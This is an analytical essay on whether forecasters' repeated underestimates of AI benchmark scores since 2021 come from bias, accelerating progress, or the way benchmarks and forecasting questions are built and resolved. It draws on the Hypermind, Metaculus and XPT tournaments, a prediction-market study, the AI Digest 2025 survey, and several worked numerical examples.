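# Do repeated underestimates of AI benchmark progress show acceleration or biased forecasters?

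## Three explanations for a run of underestimates

Since about 2021, artificial intelligence (AI) systems have often done better on standard tests than forecasters predicted. In July 2025, AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils. Superforecasters, generalists with a proven record of accuracy in forecasting tournaments, had given that outcome a 2.3% probability in a 2022 tournament, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

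Three things could explain a run of underestimates. Forecasters may be biased toward low estimates. AI progress may have sped up, so that forecasts that were reasonable at the time turned out too low. Or the underestimates may come from how benchmarks measure progress and how people choose and resolve the forecasting questions, even if forecasters are unbiased and progress has not sped up.

How to correct a forecast depends on which explanation is true. If forecasters tend to guess low, today's forecasts are probably too low as well, and a reader should adjust them upward. If progress sped up once and forecasters have since caught up, no adjustment is needed. If progress is still speeding up, even a forecast based on the current rate will be too low.

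### Benchmarks, forecasts and errors

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks on which researchers score AI systems, usually by the percentage they get right. FrontierMath, for example, consists of very hard mathematics problems whose answers a program can check. Scores cannot pass 100%, and mistakes in the test often make the real ceiling lower. As the best scores approach that ceiling, the benchmark saturates, meaning that its scores no longer distinguish good systems from better ones. Most benchmarks saturate within years or even months of their release (Ho, Denain and colleagues, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, 2025).

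A forecast can be a probability that something will happen, like the 2.3% for the Olympiad. Forecasts of a quantity, such as the best FrontierMath score at the end of a year, are usually summarized by the median, which is either the value one forecaster thinks is equally likely to be passed or missed, or the middle forecast in a group. An interval around the median shows how unsure the forecaster is. The forecasting website Metaculus publishes group medians that give recent forecasts more weight. For the Metaculus question *When will an open-source AI win a Gold Medal* (2021), also about the Mathematical Olympiad, the median date at one point was April 2026, with a quarter of the probability before February 2025 and another quarter after March 2028.

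A question resolves when its administrators settle it by its published rules, which Metaculus likens to a legal contract. The question above requires an open-source AI, so a gold medal for a company's closed model would not resolve it, though it would resolve a question about AI in general. Administrators can also declare a question ambiguous when nobody can establish the facts, or annul it when events have overturned one of its assumptions. Forecasts on such questions receive no score.

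The forecast error is the outcome minus the forecast, so an underestimate gives a positive error. The research group Epoch AI analysed a survey that asked for forecasts of scores at the end of 2025. The error was +20 percentage points on Cybench, a set of cybersecurity tasks, and −7 on SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks.

One underestimate means little. A sound median forecast falls below the outcome half the time, and an event with a probability of 2.3% happens about once in 43 tries. A run of underestimates means more. If the outcomes were independent, four sound median forecasts would all be too low once in 16 times. But the same few AI models tend to hold the record on many benchmarks, so one unexpectedly strong model can beat four forecasts at once, and the run is then closer to a single miss.

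Bias is a forecast error that keeps the same direction on average and that the forecaster could have corrected from information available at the time. Critics of forecasters tend to show only that the errors keep the same direction, not that forecasters could have corrected them. In *Learning About the Long Run*, the economists Farmer, Nakamura and Steinsson (2021) studied professional forecasts of short-term US interest rates between 1981 and 2019. Forecasts made a year ahead were too high by 0.7 percentage points on average. Standard tests treat an average error like that as a sign of irrationality, but they also assume that forecasters know the true process behind interest rates, which nobody does. The economists therefore simulated forecasters who started with reasonable but mistaken beliefs about that process and updated them perfectly with each new figure. These simulated forecasters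 made the same one-sided errors for decades.

A trend break is a lasting change in the rate of progress at some date. Acceleration is a rise in the rate of progress on a stated scale, whether it happens once, as a trend break, or continually. The definition has to include the scale because the same progress can accelerate on one scale and not on another. If an index stands at 1, 2, 4 and 8 in successive years, its yearly gain keeps growing, but it doubles once a year throughout, so progress measured in doublings is steady. METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, ran into this problem when it asked forecasters how likely a threefold acceleration of AI progress was. It defined the phrase through the growth of "effective compute", roughly the computing power behind AI training adjusted for better algorithms, but some participants still seem to have understood the question differently.

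Underestimates are also easily mistaken for evidence of acceleration, though progress can be faster than people expected without speeding up. The Forecasting Research Institute, looking ahead to questions that resolve in 2030, mentions "faster-than-expected progress" on benchmarks and in the same sentence wonders how "this acceleration" will continue.

### How each explanation works

Those who argue that forecasters are biased low usually point to how people handle exponential growth. The Foundation for American Innovation, a US think tank, describes the repeated underestimates of AI as "exponential blindness", in which people expect exponential growth to be linear. Ordinary caution could have the same effect, since a forecaster who distrusts a steep trend will lower the forecast toward a more familiar rate of growth.

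Evidence that progress sped up should come from a measure that doesn't depend on forecasts. Ho and colleagues combined 38 benchmarks into one scale of capability and found that the best models gained 0.352 units a year up to April 2024 and 0.689 units a year afterwards. A straight-line extension of the trend from September 2024 would have been slightly too low over the next year, probably because reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, arrived at that time. However, the evidence for acceleration is weaker than the two rates suggest. Their ratio, 1.95, falls just short of the twofold rise that the researchers had set as their threshold for an acceleration, and the same procedure falsely detected an acceleration 38% of the time on average in simulated data that had none.

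Benchmark scores can generate underestimates even if progress is perfectly steady and the forecaster has no lean at all. Ho and colleagues model a score as an S-shaped function of capability,

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D))),

where C is the capability of the AI model, D is the difficulty of the benchmark and α sets how steep the curve is. Let α be 1 and let C rise by exactly one unit a year, starting three units below D. The scores over seven years are then about 5, 12, 27, 50, 73, 88 and 95%. A forecaster who expects each year's gain in percentage points to equal the last one will predict 19% and see 27%, then predict 42% and see 50%. The next forecast is exactly right. After that the forecaster predicts 96% and sees 88%, and finally predicts an impossible 103% and sees 95%. Anyone who checked the record at the halfway point would find nothing but underestimates, all of them about eight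 points, and might well conclude that AI was accelerating.

The choice of questions can also bias the record. Suppose a perfectly calibrated forecaster answers 100 questions about when AI will do some particular thing, giving each event a 25% chance of happening within three years and a 50% chance within eight. After three years, about 25 of the events will have happened, all before their median dates. A review of the resolved questions would count all 25 as underestimates, while the cases where progress was slower than forecast would still be among the 75 open questions. The Olympiad question in the 2022 tournament has this problem because it asked for a year. If AI had been slow to win gold, the question would still be open. Questions about the best score on a fixed date avoid the problem because they resolve regardless of how fast progress is.

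All three explanations can be true at once. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reviewed 18 months of forecasts, including Todd's own, and gave reasons of all three kinds for Todd's misses. In early 2025 nobody could be sure that the faster trend since 2024 would last, so Todd's forecasts often fell halfway between the old rate and the new one. They gave too little weight to further acceleration. Todd also misjudged the scale, not appreciating that a rise from 2% to 4% is about as big a step as a rise from 10% to 20%.

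### A worked example

Three imaginary worlds show how much one can infer from forecast errors alone. In each, a forecaster predicts how many units an index of AI progress will gain in the coming year.

In World A, progress is always 1.0 units a year and the forecaster always predicts 0.8. In World B, the rate of progress jumps once, from 1.0 to 2.0 units a year, and the forecaster predicts last year's rate. In World C, the rate of progress rises by 0.2 every year, and the forecaster again predicts last year's rate.

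| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| World A: progress | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| World A: forecast | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| World A: error | +0.2 | +0.2 | +0.2 | +0.2 | +0.2 |
| World B: progress | 1.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| World B: forecast | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| World B: error | 0 | 0 | +1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| World C: progress | 1.2 | 1.4 | 1.6 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
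| World C: forecast | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.4 | 1.6 | 1.8 |
| World C: error | +0.2 | +0.2 | +0.2 | +0.2 | +0.2 |

Worlds A and C have identical forecast errors, although progress is constant in one and accelerates every year in the other. Someone who saw only the errors could not tell which world they came from.

Simple extrapolation, a forecast that continues the past rate by a fixed rule with no human judgement, does separate them. In World A it is right every year, so the forecaster did worse than an available method, which is bias by the definition above. In World C the forecaster uses simple extrapolation, and it falls 0.2 short each time. But by the fifth year that forecaster has seen four equal misses in a row, and someone who still does not add 0.2 is starting to ignore available information too.

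World B, with its single large miss, depends on a forecaster who accepts the new rate at once. Real forecasters cannot, because one good year may be a fluke. Edge, Laubach and Williams (2004), in *Learning and Shifts in Long-Run Productivity Growth*, examined a real trend break of this sort. Growth in US output per hour picked up in the middle of the 1990s, but the Congressional Budget Office's estimate of its long-run rate was 1.3% a year in early 1995, 1.2% in 1997 and 1.8% in 1999, and only in 2001 did it reach 2.7%. A simple rule tracks such estimates closely:

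new estimate = old estimate + λ × (latest growth − old estimate).

The economists set λ at 0.115 for yearly data, so a forecaster moves their estimate about a ninth of the way toward each new figure. That caution is sensible when ordinary yearly swings are as large as the shift in the trend, as they were for productivity.

In World B, the jump from 1.0 to 2.0 gives this cautious learner errors of +1.0, +0.89, +0.78, +0.69 and +0.61. The error takes six years to fall below half its starting size. So a single trend break can cause a long run of underestimates without bias or further acceleration. The errors do shrink, unlike in Worlds A and C, but the shrinkage would be hard to see over two or three noisy years. The run would be shorter with steadier data, because the forecaster would rightly learn faster.

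The comparison with simple extrapolation also splits any single error into two parts:

error = (outcome − extrapolation) + (extrapolation − forecast).

Suppose an index gains 2.0 units when simple extrapolation predicted 1.6 and the forecaster predicted 1.4. Of the forecaster's 0.6-unit underestimate, 0.4 comes from progress exceeding the past trend and 0.2 from the forecaster predicting less than that trend. This split is only as reliable as the extrapolation, which depends on the scale and the period used to measure the past rate. For a forecast made in 2025, a rate measured before April 2024 on the scale of Ho and colleagues would be half the rate measured after it.

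### Telling the explanations apart

If forecasters generally expected too little from technology, they should also have underestimated progress outside AI, but in the 2022 tournament they did not. Superforecasters' median forecast was that machines would capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the actual figure was 0.01 million. This is evidence against a general bias, but it doesn't rule out one that appears only when growth is exponential.

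Different groups also missed by different amounts, which is hard to explain by acceleration alone. According to Todd, superforecasters and the general public underestimated the outcomes most, AI experts came closer, and the heads of AI companies guessed slightly too high. *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of very fast progress, was also too high. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated that actual progress on its quantitative measures was about 65% of the scenario's pace, and later revised that to about 75%. Still, these differences do not prove bias. If AI sped up for reasons that nobody could have foreseen, the people who had already expected fast progress would look best, whether or not they had good grounds for it.

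The table sets out the pattern to expect if each explanation were the only one at work.

| Evidence | Forecasters lean low | Progress sped up | Scale and choice of questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors over time | Positive each year, with no tendency to shrink | After one trend break, a large error and then smaller ones; under continual acceleration, positive each year | Positive while scores climb the lower half of the S-curve, negative near saturation; date questions that resolve first come in early |
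| Errors of simple extrapolation | Around zero | Positive for a while after a trend break; positive each year under continual acceleration | Positive, then negative, in percentage points; around zero on a scale that straightens the S-curve |
| Errors in other subjects | Positive too, at least where growth is exponential | No common direction | Positive wherever the scores or questions have the same form |
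| Errors of different groups | Unequal, with the same groups lowest each time | Positive for most groups at the same time; smallest for those who already expected fast progress | Similar for all groups that answer the same questions in the same way |

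## Forecasting tournaments: what the resolved questions show

Tournament organisers collect predictions in advance, then resolve the questions and score the participants. Because nobody can revise a forecast afterwards, tournament records are firmer evidence about underestimates than people's memories of what they expected. The evidence is limited, though, because few tournament questions have asked about AI benchmarks, and one new model can decide several of them at once.

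### Hypermind: four benchmarks in 2021

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning professor at Berkeley, commissioned the forecasting platform Hypermind to run a contest on four benchmarks. His research group had created two of them, MATH and MMLU. MATH consists of problems from mathematics contests for strong high-school students, and MMLU of multiple-choice exam questions at levels from high school to professional. The other two were Something Something v2, which tests whether a system recognises what happens in a video, and an adversarial version of CIFAR-10, which tests whether a system still recognises pictures altered slightly to fool it.

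Between 60 and 70 people gave probability distributions for what the best score on each benchmark would be on 30 June of 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025. The first four questions resolved in June 2022.

| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Best score reached | Error in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% | +37.6 |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% | +10.4 |
| Something Something v2 | 73.0% | 75.3% | +2.3 |
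| CIFAR-10, adversarial | 70.4% | 66.6% | −3.8 |

The MATH and MMLU scores fell outside the forecasters' 90% intervals, which should contain nine in ten outcomes, while the other two scores fell inside. Planned Obsolescence, a blog about AI, reviewed the contest in 2023 and noted that the forecasters had thought a MATH score above 20% extremely unlikely.

The forecasters expected progress on MATH to speed up. In August 2021 the best model scored 6.9%, and they forecast about 13, 21, 31 and 52% for the next four Junes, so the yearly gain would grow from 6 points to 21. "Exponential blindness" does not describe those forecasts. Steinhardt was surprised at the time by how high the 2025 forecast was, but a score of about 50% arrived three years early. The miss was also large in log-odds, a scale that stretches both ends of the percentage range, where the forecasters had expected about a quarter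 of the first year's gain.

The forecasts look better still when compared with simple extrapolation, because on both MATH and MMLU they were closer to the outcome, though still too low. The best reported score on MATH was about 7% when it was released in January 2021, so an extrapolation in August would have predicted roughly 7% for the following June. The forecast was 6 points higher than that, and the outcome was 43 points higher. On MMLU the best score in 2021 was 44%, the same as at the benchmark's release in 2020, so extrapolation would have predicted no change. The forecast was 13 points above that flat trend, and the outcome was 23 points above it.

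A few months of unchanged scores are a poor basis for a trend, but other evidence from 2021 also suggested slow progress on MATH. "Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset" found that accuracy rose very slowly as models grew, and concluded that substantial progress would take better algorithms as well as bigger models.

The MATH error in 2022 was so large mainly because Google researchers released Minerva, a language model trained further on mathematical text, on the day the question resolved. Minerva raised the record from about 7% to 50.3%. If the question had closed a day earlier, the forecast of 12.7% would have been too high. Still, a later release would only have postponed the underestimate. The forecasts from August 2021 put the best MATH score at 21% in June 2023, when it was 69.6%, and at 52% in June 2025. By 2025, models were scoring above 97% on MATH-500, a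 subset of 500 problems.

### Surprising progress or poor forecasters?

After the first results, Steinhardt asked whether progress had been surprising or the forecasters had done a bad job. There were reasons to suspect the forecasters. The prize pool was $5,000 per benchmark for all four years, or about $20 per person per question. Professional forecasters work mostly on geopolitics, so their skill may not carry over to machine learning. Hypermind's interface also limited how wide a distribution people could enter, so some intervals were narrower than the forecasters wanted. A participant later suspected that showing the current score on a plot led less informed forecasters to predict scores too close to it.

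The interface's limit on the width of distributions could explain why an outcome fell outside an interval, but not why the central forecast for MATH was 38 points too low. Eli Lifland, a participant who published the forecasts on a blog, estimated a 90% chance that the MATH result would have exceeded Lifland's own 95th percentile even with a better interface. For MMLU, Lifland estimated a 40% chance that a wider distribution would have included the result.

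Steinhardt also compared the result with a forecast from Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a good track record and a particular interest in AI. For about $2,500, the group had predicted the best MATH score in 2026, using software that let it enter any probability distribution. Minerva's score of 50.3% in June 2022 was around the 75th percentile of that forecast, so Samotsvety had given only about a one-in-four chance to a higher score in 2026.

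Subject knowledge did not help much either. Steinhardt had expected slower progress than the Hypermind forecasters did, and guessed that the typical machine-learning researcher expected even slower progress. Nobody could check that guess, because researchers had registered hardly any forecasts.

Better pay, less restrictive software and expertise therefore did not remove the error. Whether it was bias depends on whether people could have known better in 2021. One reader of Steinhardt's results argued that they could have, by looking at earlier benchmarks. On LAMBADA, where a model must guess the last word of a passage, scores had risen from 7.3% to 49% within a year of the first paper. The reader thought even a MATH score of 80% had deserved more than a 5% chance, but admitted to having the benefit of hindsight. LAMBADA is also only one example, and a fair test would need scores from the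 first years of many benchmarks, including those on which progress stayed slow.

### The second round, June 2023

In July 2022 Steinhardt published personal forecasts for June 2023. The best scores by then were 69.6% on MATH and 86.4% on MMLU. Steinhardt had slightly overestimated the MATH score, which fell at the 41st percentile of the forecast distribution, and modestly underestimated the MMLU score, which fell at the 66th. The Metaculus crowd had forecast slightly faster progress on both benchmarks and did about as well as Steinhardt or a little better. Both sets of forecasts were close a year after the largest miss in the contest, with errors in both directions.

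Hypermind's forecasters did well on MATH, but the MMLU score again fell far outside their distribution. There is a good case that the MMLU forecast was biased. In July 2022, the median forecast for June 2023 was 72.5%. Steinhardt pointed out publicly that combining two existing language models, Minerva and Chinchilla, would already give 74.2%, more than the forecast for a year later. The forecasters had about another month to respond, but their final forecast was still much too low.

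However, some forecasters had information that others lacked. One participant in both Hypermind and a later tournament skipped the MMLU question because they had learned the score of OpenAI's GPT-4, which set the record that decided the question, many months before the public did. Forecasters without such access had no way of knowing the score, which explains part of their error on MMLU.

Steinhardt's review of the MATH forecast shows how a careful forecaster can still lean low. Steinhardt had listed several possible sources of improvement, such as larger models and better prompting, and assumed that only some would come through, but most did. Steinhardt also overlooked that larger models usually train on more data, and that a new record-holder might be worse than the old one in some respect. The version of GPT-4 that set the record, for example, was trained on much less mathematical text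 than Minerva. These two omissions pushed the forecast in opposite directions, and the result was close to the middle of Steinhardt's range.

The results also depended on which scores the rules allowed. The paper that reported the 69.6% also described a method that added about ten points, but it used training data that the contest prohibited. If the contest had allowed that method, Steinhardt's slight overestimate on MATH would probably have been an underestimate. The contest also barred calculators, because a program with a calculator can solve some competition problems by trying every possible answer. Six weeks after the closing date, researchers reported 84.3% for a version of GPT-4 that could write and run code, and readers disagreed about whether such a score should count under Metaculus's less explicit rules. Differences in rules can therefore change the answer to a question about "the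 best MATH score" by more than the error of a typical forecast.

### Metaculus: low on benchmarks, high on other measures

Hypermind's contest covered little besides benchmarks. In 2019, the foundation Open Philanthropy commissioned a larger set of questions from Metaculus that also covered other signs of AI progress. Participants competed for prize money on 111 questions with horizons from six months to more than six years. By June 2023, 69 had resolved unambiguously, and Javier Prieto analysed the results for the foundation.

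The questions covered four topics: the best scores on benchmarks; computing power, such as the performance per dollar of the best graphics processor; the number of papers in a branch of machine learning that would appear before a given date; and economic indicators, such as the market value of technology companies.

To look for bias, Prieto recorded each outcome's percentile in the Metaculus distribution as it stood when the question closed. If the forecasts are sound, outcomes should be spread evenly over the percentiles, with a tenth below the 10th percentile and half below the median. Across all 69 questions, the spread was even enough that a standard statistical test found no bias.

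But the forecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated it on computing power and publications. They also overestimated the economic indicators, but that error was small enough to be chance. The difference between the errors on benchmarks and those on the other kinds of question was statistically significant, though less clearly so for the economic indicators.

The same crowd, competing for prizes in the same tournament, underestimated benchmark progress and overestimated computing power, which does not fit well with the idea that forecasters expect too little of AI in general. Prieto considered the possibility that AI advanced surprisingly fast on well-defined tests while the attention it received and its effects on the economy lagged behind, but also saw problems with that reading. One of the computing questions used the TOP500 list of supercomputers, most of which run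 numerical simulations and have little to do with AI. The number of papers over six months may depend more on conference deadlines than on growth in the field. Most of the questions also resolved before or soon after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, so they cover little of the period in which AI became commercially important.

The tournament was also not very accurate overall. Prieto used a log score, which rewards forecasters for putting high probability on what happens. A forecast that spreads probability evenly over the whole range scores zero. The average score was 0.70, compared with 2.17 for all Metaculus questions about quantities, and about 70% of the forecasts scored above zero.

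A Metaculus employee replied that these figures make the forecasters look worse than they were. Even a perfect forecast of the sum of two dice beats a forecast that gives every sum the same probability only two times out of three, because on the other throws an unlikely sum comes up. Many of the AI questions also closed more than a year before they resolved, which is unusual for Metaculus, so comparing scores at closing time is unfair to the AI forecasters. The log score did not get worse when the wait between closing and resolution was longer, or better when there were more forecasters.

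Prieto found no common cause behind the largest errors, which included forecasts about computing, the economy and benchmarks. None depended on a last-minute paper, unlike the MATH question in 2022. When forecasts were too high, they were often far too high, with the outcome more likely to fall below the 10th percentile than between the 10th and the 50th.

Metaculus records from before the surprises of 2022 show no clear tendency to underestimate AI progress. In late 2019 and early 2020, a mix of top Metaculus forecasters and AI safety experts answered a separate series of questions, and Prieto found no bias in the 34 that resolved. An analysis from July 2021 looked at 64 resolved AI questions and found weak, inconclusive signs that forecasters expected faster progress than occurred. If a lasting habit of guessing low caused the later underestimates, these records should show some trace of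 it. However, they include too few questions to examine benchmarks separately, so forecasts that were too high on other questions could have hidden a tendency to guess low on benchmarks.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The 2.3% forecast for the Olympiad gold medal came from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT). The Forecasting Research Institute ran it from June to October 2022 with 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on subjects such as AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. Participants went through four stages of forecasting and discussion. They earned rewards for accuracy and for written arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate, because the organisers wanted to know whether people who disagreed could persuade each other.

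By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved. The organisers report the probability each group gave to the AI results that occurred. QuALITY, one of the benchmarks, tests whether a model can answer questions about long texts.

| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
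| Gold-medal standard at the Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

If these figures are the chances of doing at least this well, sound forecasts of a score should average about 50% over many questions. This test should exclude the Olympiad question, which was about a date. The three benchmark scores average 12% for superforecasters and 30% for domain experts. If the scores were independent, sound forecasts would average 12% or less about once in 120 tries, and 30% or less about once in 8. But the same improvements in language models raised all three scores. If the scores were perfectly correlated, sound forecasts would average 12% or less about once in 8 tries. The evidence against the superforecasters is therefore strong if the scores were independent and weak if they were closely linked. The evidence against the experts is weak in either case.

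The superforecasters' first forecasts for MATH were much worse than their final ones. In the initial stage, when the median submission came in July 2022, their 95th percentile for the best score in 2024 was 55%, hardly above Minerva's recent score. They had evidently missed the news of Minerva or had not had time to use it. By the final stage, some participants were citing Steinhardt's results, and one took them as a warning against underestimating progress. The experts' final median for 2024 was 80%, almost the same as Steinhardt's forecast of 80.7%. Forecasters raised their forecasts after the surprise, but not by enough.

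Forecasters had no score to follow from year to year for the Olympiad. Metaculus forecasters reacted to the MATH result of June 2022 by moving their expected date for an open-source AI winning a gold medal from roughly ten years away to roughly seven. Even after seeing a huge jump in one kind of competition mathematics, they still expected success in another kind only around the end of the decade.

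By contrast, superforecasters and domain experts both overestimated progress in climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while superforecasters had predicted $4.50 and experts $3.50. The experts' median forecast for direct air capture of carbon dioxide was 0.60 million tonnes a year, nearly twice the superforecasters' and sixty times the actual figure. In both fields, the experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters did, which put them closer to the truth on AI and further from it on climate. The experts' smaller errors on AI may therefore come as much from optimism about their own field as from knowing more about AI.

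Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and domain experts were about equally accurate, and both did far better than educated members of the public. Individual forecasters did not beat two mechanical rules, one predicting no change and the other continuing the current trend. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. There is weak evidence that this median beat the no-change rule, but it did not beat the trend rule.

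The comparison covers all 38 questions together, and most of them were not about AI benchmarks, so it does not show that people should have forecast AI progress by extrapolation alone. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that the rules did well partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen, or quantities that change slowly. Neither description fits AI benchmark scores after 2021.

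On the MATH benchmark, extrapolation could give a forecast that was too low or too high, depending on the period chosen. Continuing the flat scores of early 2021 would have given about 7% for June 2022, which was 43 points too low and further off than the forecast from Hypermind's crowd. Continuing the rise from August 2021 to June 2022 in a straight line would have given nearly 100% by June 2023, when the best score was 69.6%.

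Most of the XPT's AI questions have not resolved yet. One asks about the cost of the most expensive AI training run by 2030, and both the experts and the superforecasters predicted only about $100–180 million. The blog Planned Obsolescence called this a massive underestimate and in 2023 expected a run costing more than $1 billion by 2025. A reader of the blog found in the XPT's data that the experts had started with much higher figures than the superforecasters and lowered them after discussion, while the superforecasters raised theirs by a smaller amount. If the experts' early forecasts prove right, discussion will have made them less accurate.

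### A million forecasts

The three tournaments together settled only a few dozen questions about AI benchmarks. In October 2026 a Tel Aviv University team led by the psychologist Michael Gilead published a much larger study in PNAS, covering 1,014,122 forecasts from Metaculus, Manifold, Polymarket and Kalshi over ten years and in twelve domains. On Polymarket and Kalshi, people bet real money, and the price of a contract serves as the probability of the event.

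The main finding was that the probabilities were well calibrated, so events given a 70% chance, for example, happened about 70% of the time. *The knowability of the future*, an earlier version of the paper, reports that this was already true early on, when information was scarce. Tabarrok (2026), in *Prediction Markets Are Accurate*, took the result to confirm what economists who favour such markets already believed.

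According to a Russian-language news report, NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские ученые попробовали ответить на вопрос* (2026), the platforms overestimated the probability of events in technology, military conflict and international relations, and underestimated it for events connected with elections. Technology forecasters on these sites therefore tend to expect too much to happen, the opposite of the pattern on AI benchmarks.

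Technology includes much more than AI, and the overestimate may not be specific to technology. Forecasters made the same error with wars and diplomacy, so they may give too much probability to notable, widely discussed events. Yes-or-no questions also differ from questions about scores, so someone can overestimate the chance that a company will launch a product by December and still underestimate how many points the product will gain on a test.

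A million forecasts can also be well calibrated overall and still have large errors in one category. Suppose forecasters give 60% to each of 100 technology events, of which 50 happen, and 60% to each of 100 election events, of which 70 happen. In total, 120 of the 200 events happen, which is exactly 60%, so the two errors cancel. Errors also cancelled in Prieto's Metaculus analysis, where forecasts showed no bias over all 69 questions but tended to be too low on the benchmark questions among them.

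Decker (2026), in *Do Prediction Markets Create Information?*, objects that calibration is a poor standard. In a sport without draws, a market that gave every team a 50% chance in every match would be perfectly calibrated but uninformative. Decker prefers the Brier score, the average squared gap between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. The uninformative market would score 0.25, while one that named the winner with certainty and was wrong 1% of the time would score 0.01, even though its calibration would be slightly off. Decker finds that markets also do well on this measure against most alternative forecasts.

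The objection matters less for the question of underestimates, which depends on the direction of the errors. But the Brier score does not show that direction, because squaring the gap between forecast and outcome removes its sign. A forecaster who gives 30% to an event that happens and one who gives 70% to an event that does not happen both score 0.49, though the first forecast was too low and the second too high.

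## Forecasts by people who follow AI closely, 2025 and 2026

The superforecasters in the 2022 tournament were generalists, and much of Hypermind's crowd seems not to have followed machine learning closely either. If such people guess low because they do not know the trends, forecasters who follow AI closely should do better. Those who expect AI to transform the world within a few years should, if anything, guess too high. Between the end of 2024 and early 2026, several such forecasters published numerical predictions, and most of them have since publicly scored their own results.

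### The AI Digest survey for 2025

At the end of 2024 the website AI Digest asked people to predict how far AI would get by the end of 2025. The 421 respondents came mainly from its newsletter and its posts on X. Epoch AI, which reviewed the results with AI Digest and the group behind *AI 2027*, describes the respondents as fairly junior. About three quarters had some professional or academic experience of AI, but most of those had five years or less. Half of the respondents expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030, and 90% expected this by 2040.

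Five of the questions were about benchmarks. RE-Bench has seven open-ended machine-learning problems, scored so that the starting code gets 0 and a human expert gets 1. OSWorld tests simple computer tasks, such as adding page numbers to a document. AI Digest also asked about the combined annualized revenue (the latest month's revenue times twelve) of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, and about public concern. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced its reasoning model o3, which sharply raised two of the starting scores.

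| Question | Value at the start | Median forecast | Outcome | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | +0.03 |
| FrontierMath | 2% (24% after o3) | 40% | 40.7% | +0.7 points |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | +12.6 points |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% | +20 points |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55% (71.7% after o3) | 88% | 80.9% | −7.1 points |
| Revenue of the three companies | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | +$14.4 billion |
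| Americans who name technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% | −1.4 points |

These forecasts were much better than the ones Hypermind's crowd made in 2021. In log-odds, the median forecasts for the four percentage scores together predicted 80% of the gains that followed, measured from the scores after o3, or 88% measured from the scores before o3. On MATH, Hypermind's forecasters expected about a quarter of the first year's gain. The remaining shortfall could easily be due to chance, since there are only four benchmarks and one of the four errors is in the opposite direction.

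The near-perfect forecast for FrontierMath was partly luck. The median forecast was around 30% below the eventual score among respondents who answered before o3, and around 10% above it among those who answered afterwards. The later group also started from a high number. OpenAI had measured the 24% itself, and o3 scored no more than 18.7% in the Epoch AI tests used to settle the question. The o3 announcement moved the median from too low to too high within a few weeks, among people from the same pool answering the same question. A fixed habit of guessing low would not produce that shift. Epoch AI's reviewer also overreacted to o3, expecting in May 2025 that the score would clearly pass 50% by the end of the year.

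Only a few dozen respondents explained their forecasts, but their reasons help distinguish different types of error. On Cybench, some wrote about how hard the tasks were and did not extend the trend. That seems like bias, because they could have looked up the trend. Others thought AI companies would avoid reporting high scores, because these might suggest that their models were good at cyberattacks and bring more scrutiny. These respondents misjudged what companies would publish rather than how fast AI would improve.

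The median forecast of 88% on SWE-bench Verified required a single model to solve more problems than all the models Epoch AI had tested put together, which had solved 87%. Forecasters did have sensible reasons to expect more progress. Companies tune their models for this benchmark, and scores often rise quickly to saturation once they start to climb steeply.

Some of the outcomes are also uncertain. Epoch AI first gave the OSWorld result as 66.3% and later corrected it to 72.6%, which doubled the forecast error. OSWorld's maintainers also changed most of its tasks in July 2025, so scores from the beginning and end of the year are not quite comparable. The RE-Bench result comes from one model, Gemini 3 Pro, on five of the seven tasks, and another model might have scored higher.

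Stale starting values affected several answers. AI Digest updated its reference scores only some weeks after the survey opened, and a few respondents reasoned about SWE-bench Verified from 55% when o3 had already reached 71.7%. The survey's starting revenue of $4.7 billion relied on an OpenAI figure from August 2024, while Epoch AI puts the true December total at about $6.4 billion. The median forecast implied growth of 3.4 times, which would have given about $22 billion from the higher starting value. The old figure accounts for roughly two fifths of the $14.4 billion error. The rest came from underestimating growth, since revenue rose about 4.8 times in a year and many respondents had extrapolated a rate of two to three.

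Respondents could also give an interval that should contain the outcome 80% of the time. On the benchmarks, the share of intervals that contained it ranged from 70% (Cybench) to 87% (SWE-bench Verified), which is good calibration. For revenue, the share was 58%. In this survey, people who expected extraordinary progress were about right on test scores, greatly underestimated revenue, and overestimated how much the public would worry.

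Respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 forecast higher benchmark scores than those who expected them later, but their forecasts were slightly less accurate, by a margin well within chance. If progress had sped up unexpectedly, the respondents who already expected rapid progress should have been more accurate.

### *AI 2027* and its grades

Three staff members of the AI Futures Project finished 10th, 16th and 41st out of 413 in the survey, according to the project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*. Their least accurate answers, on SWE-bench Verified and RE-Bench, were too high. The project's April 2025 scenario, *AI 2027*, also mostly erred on the high side.

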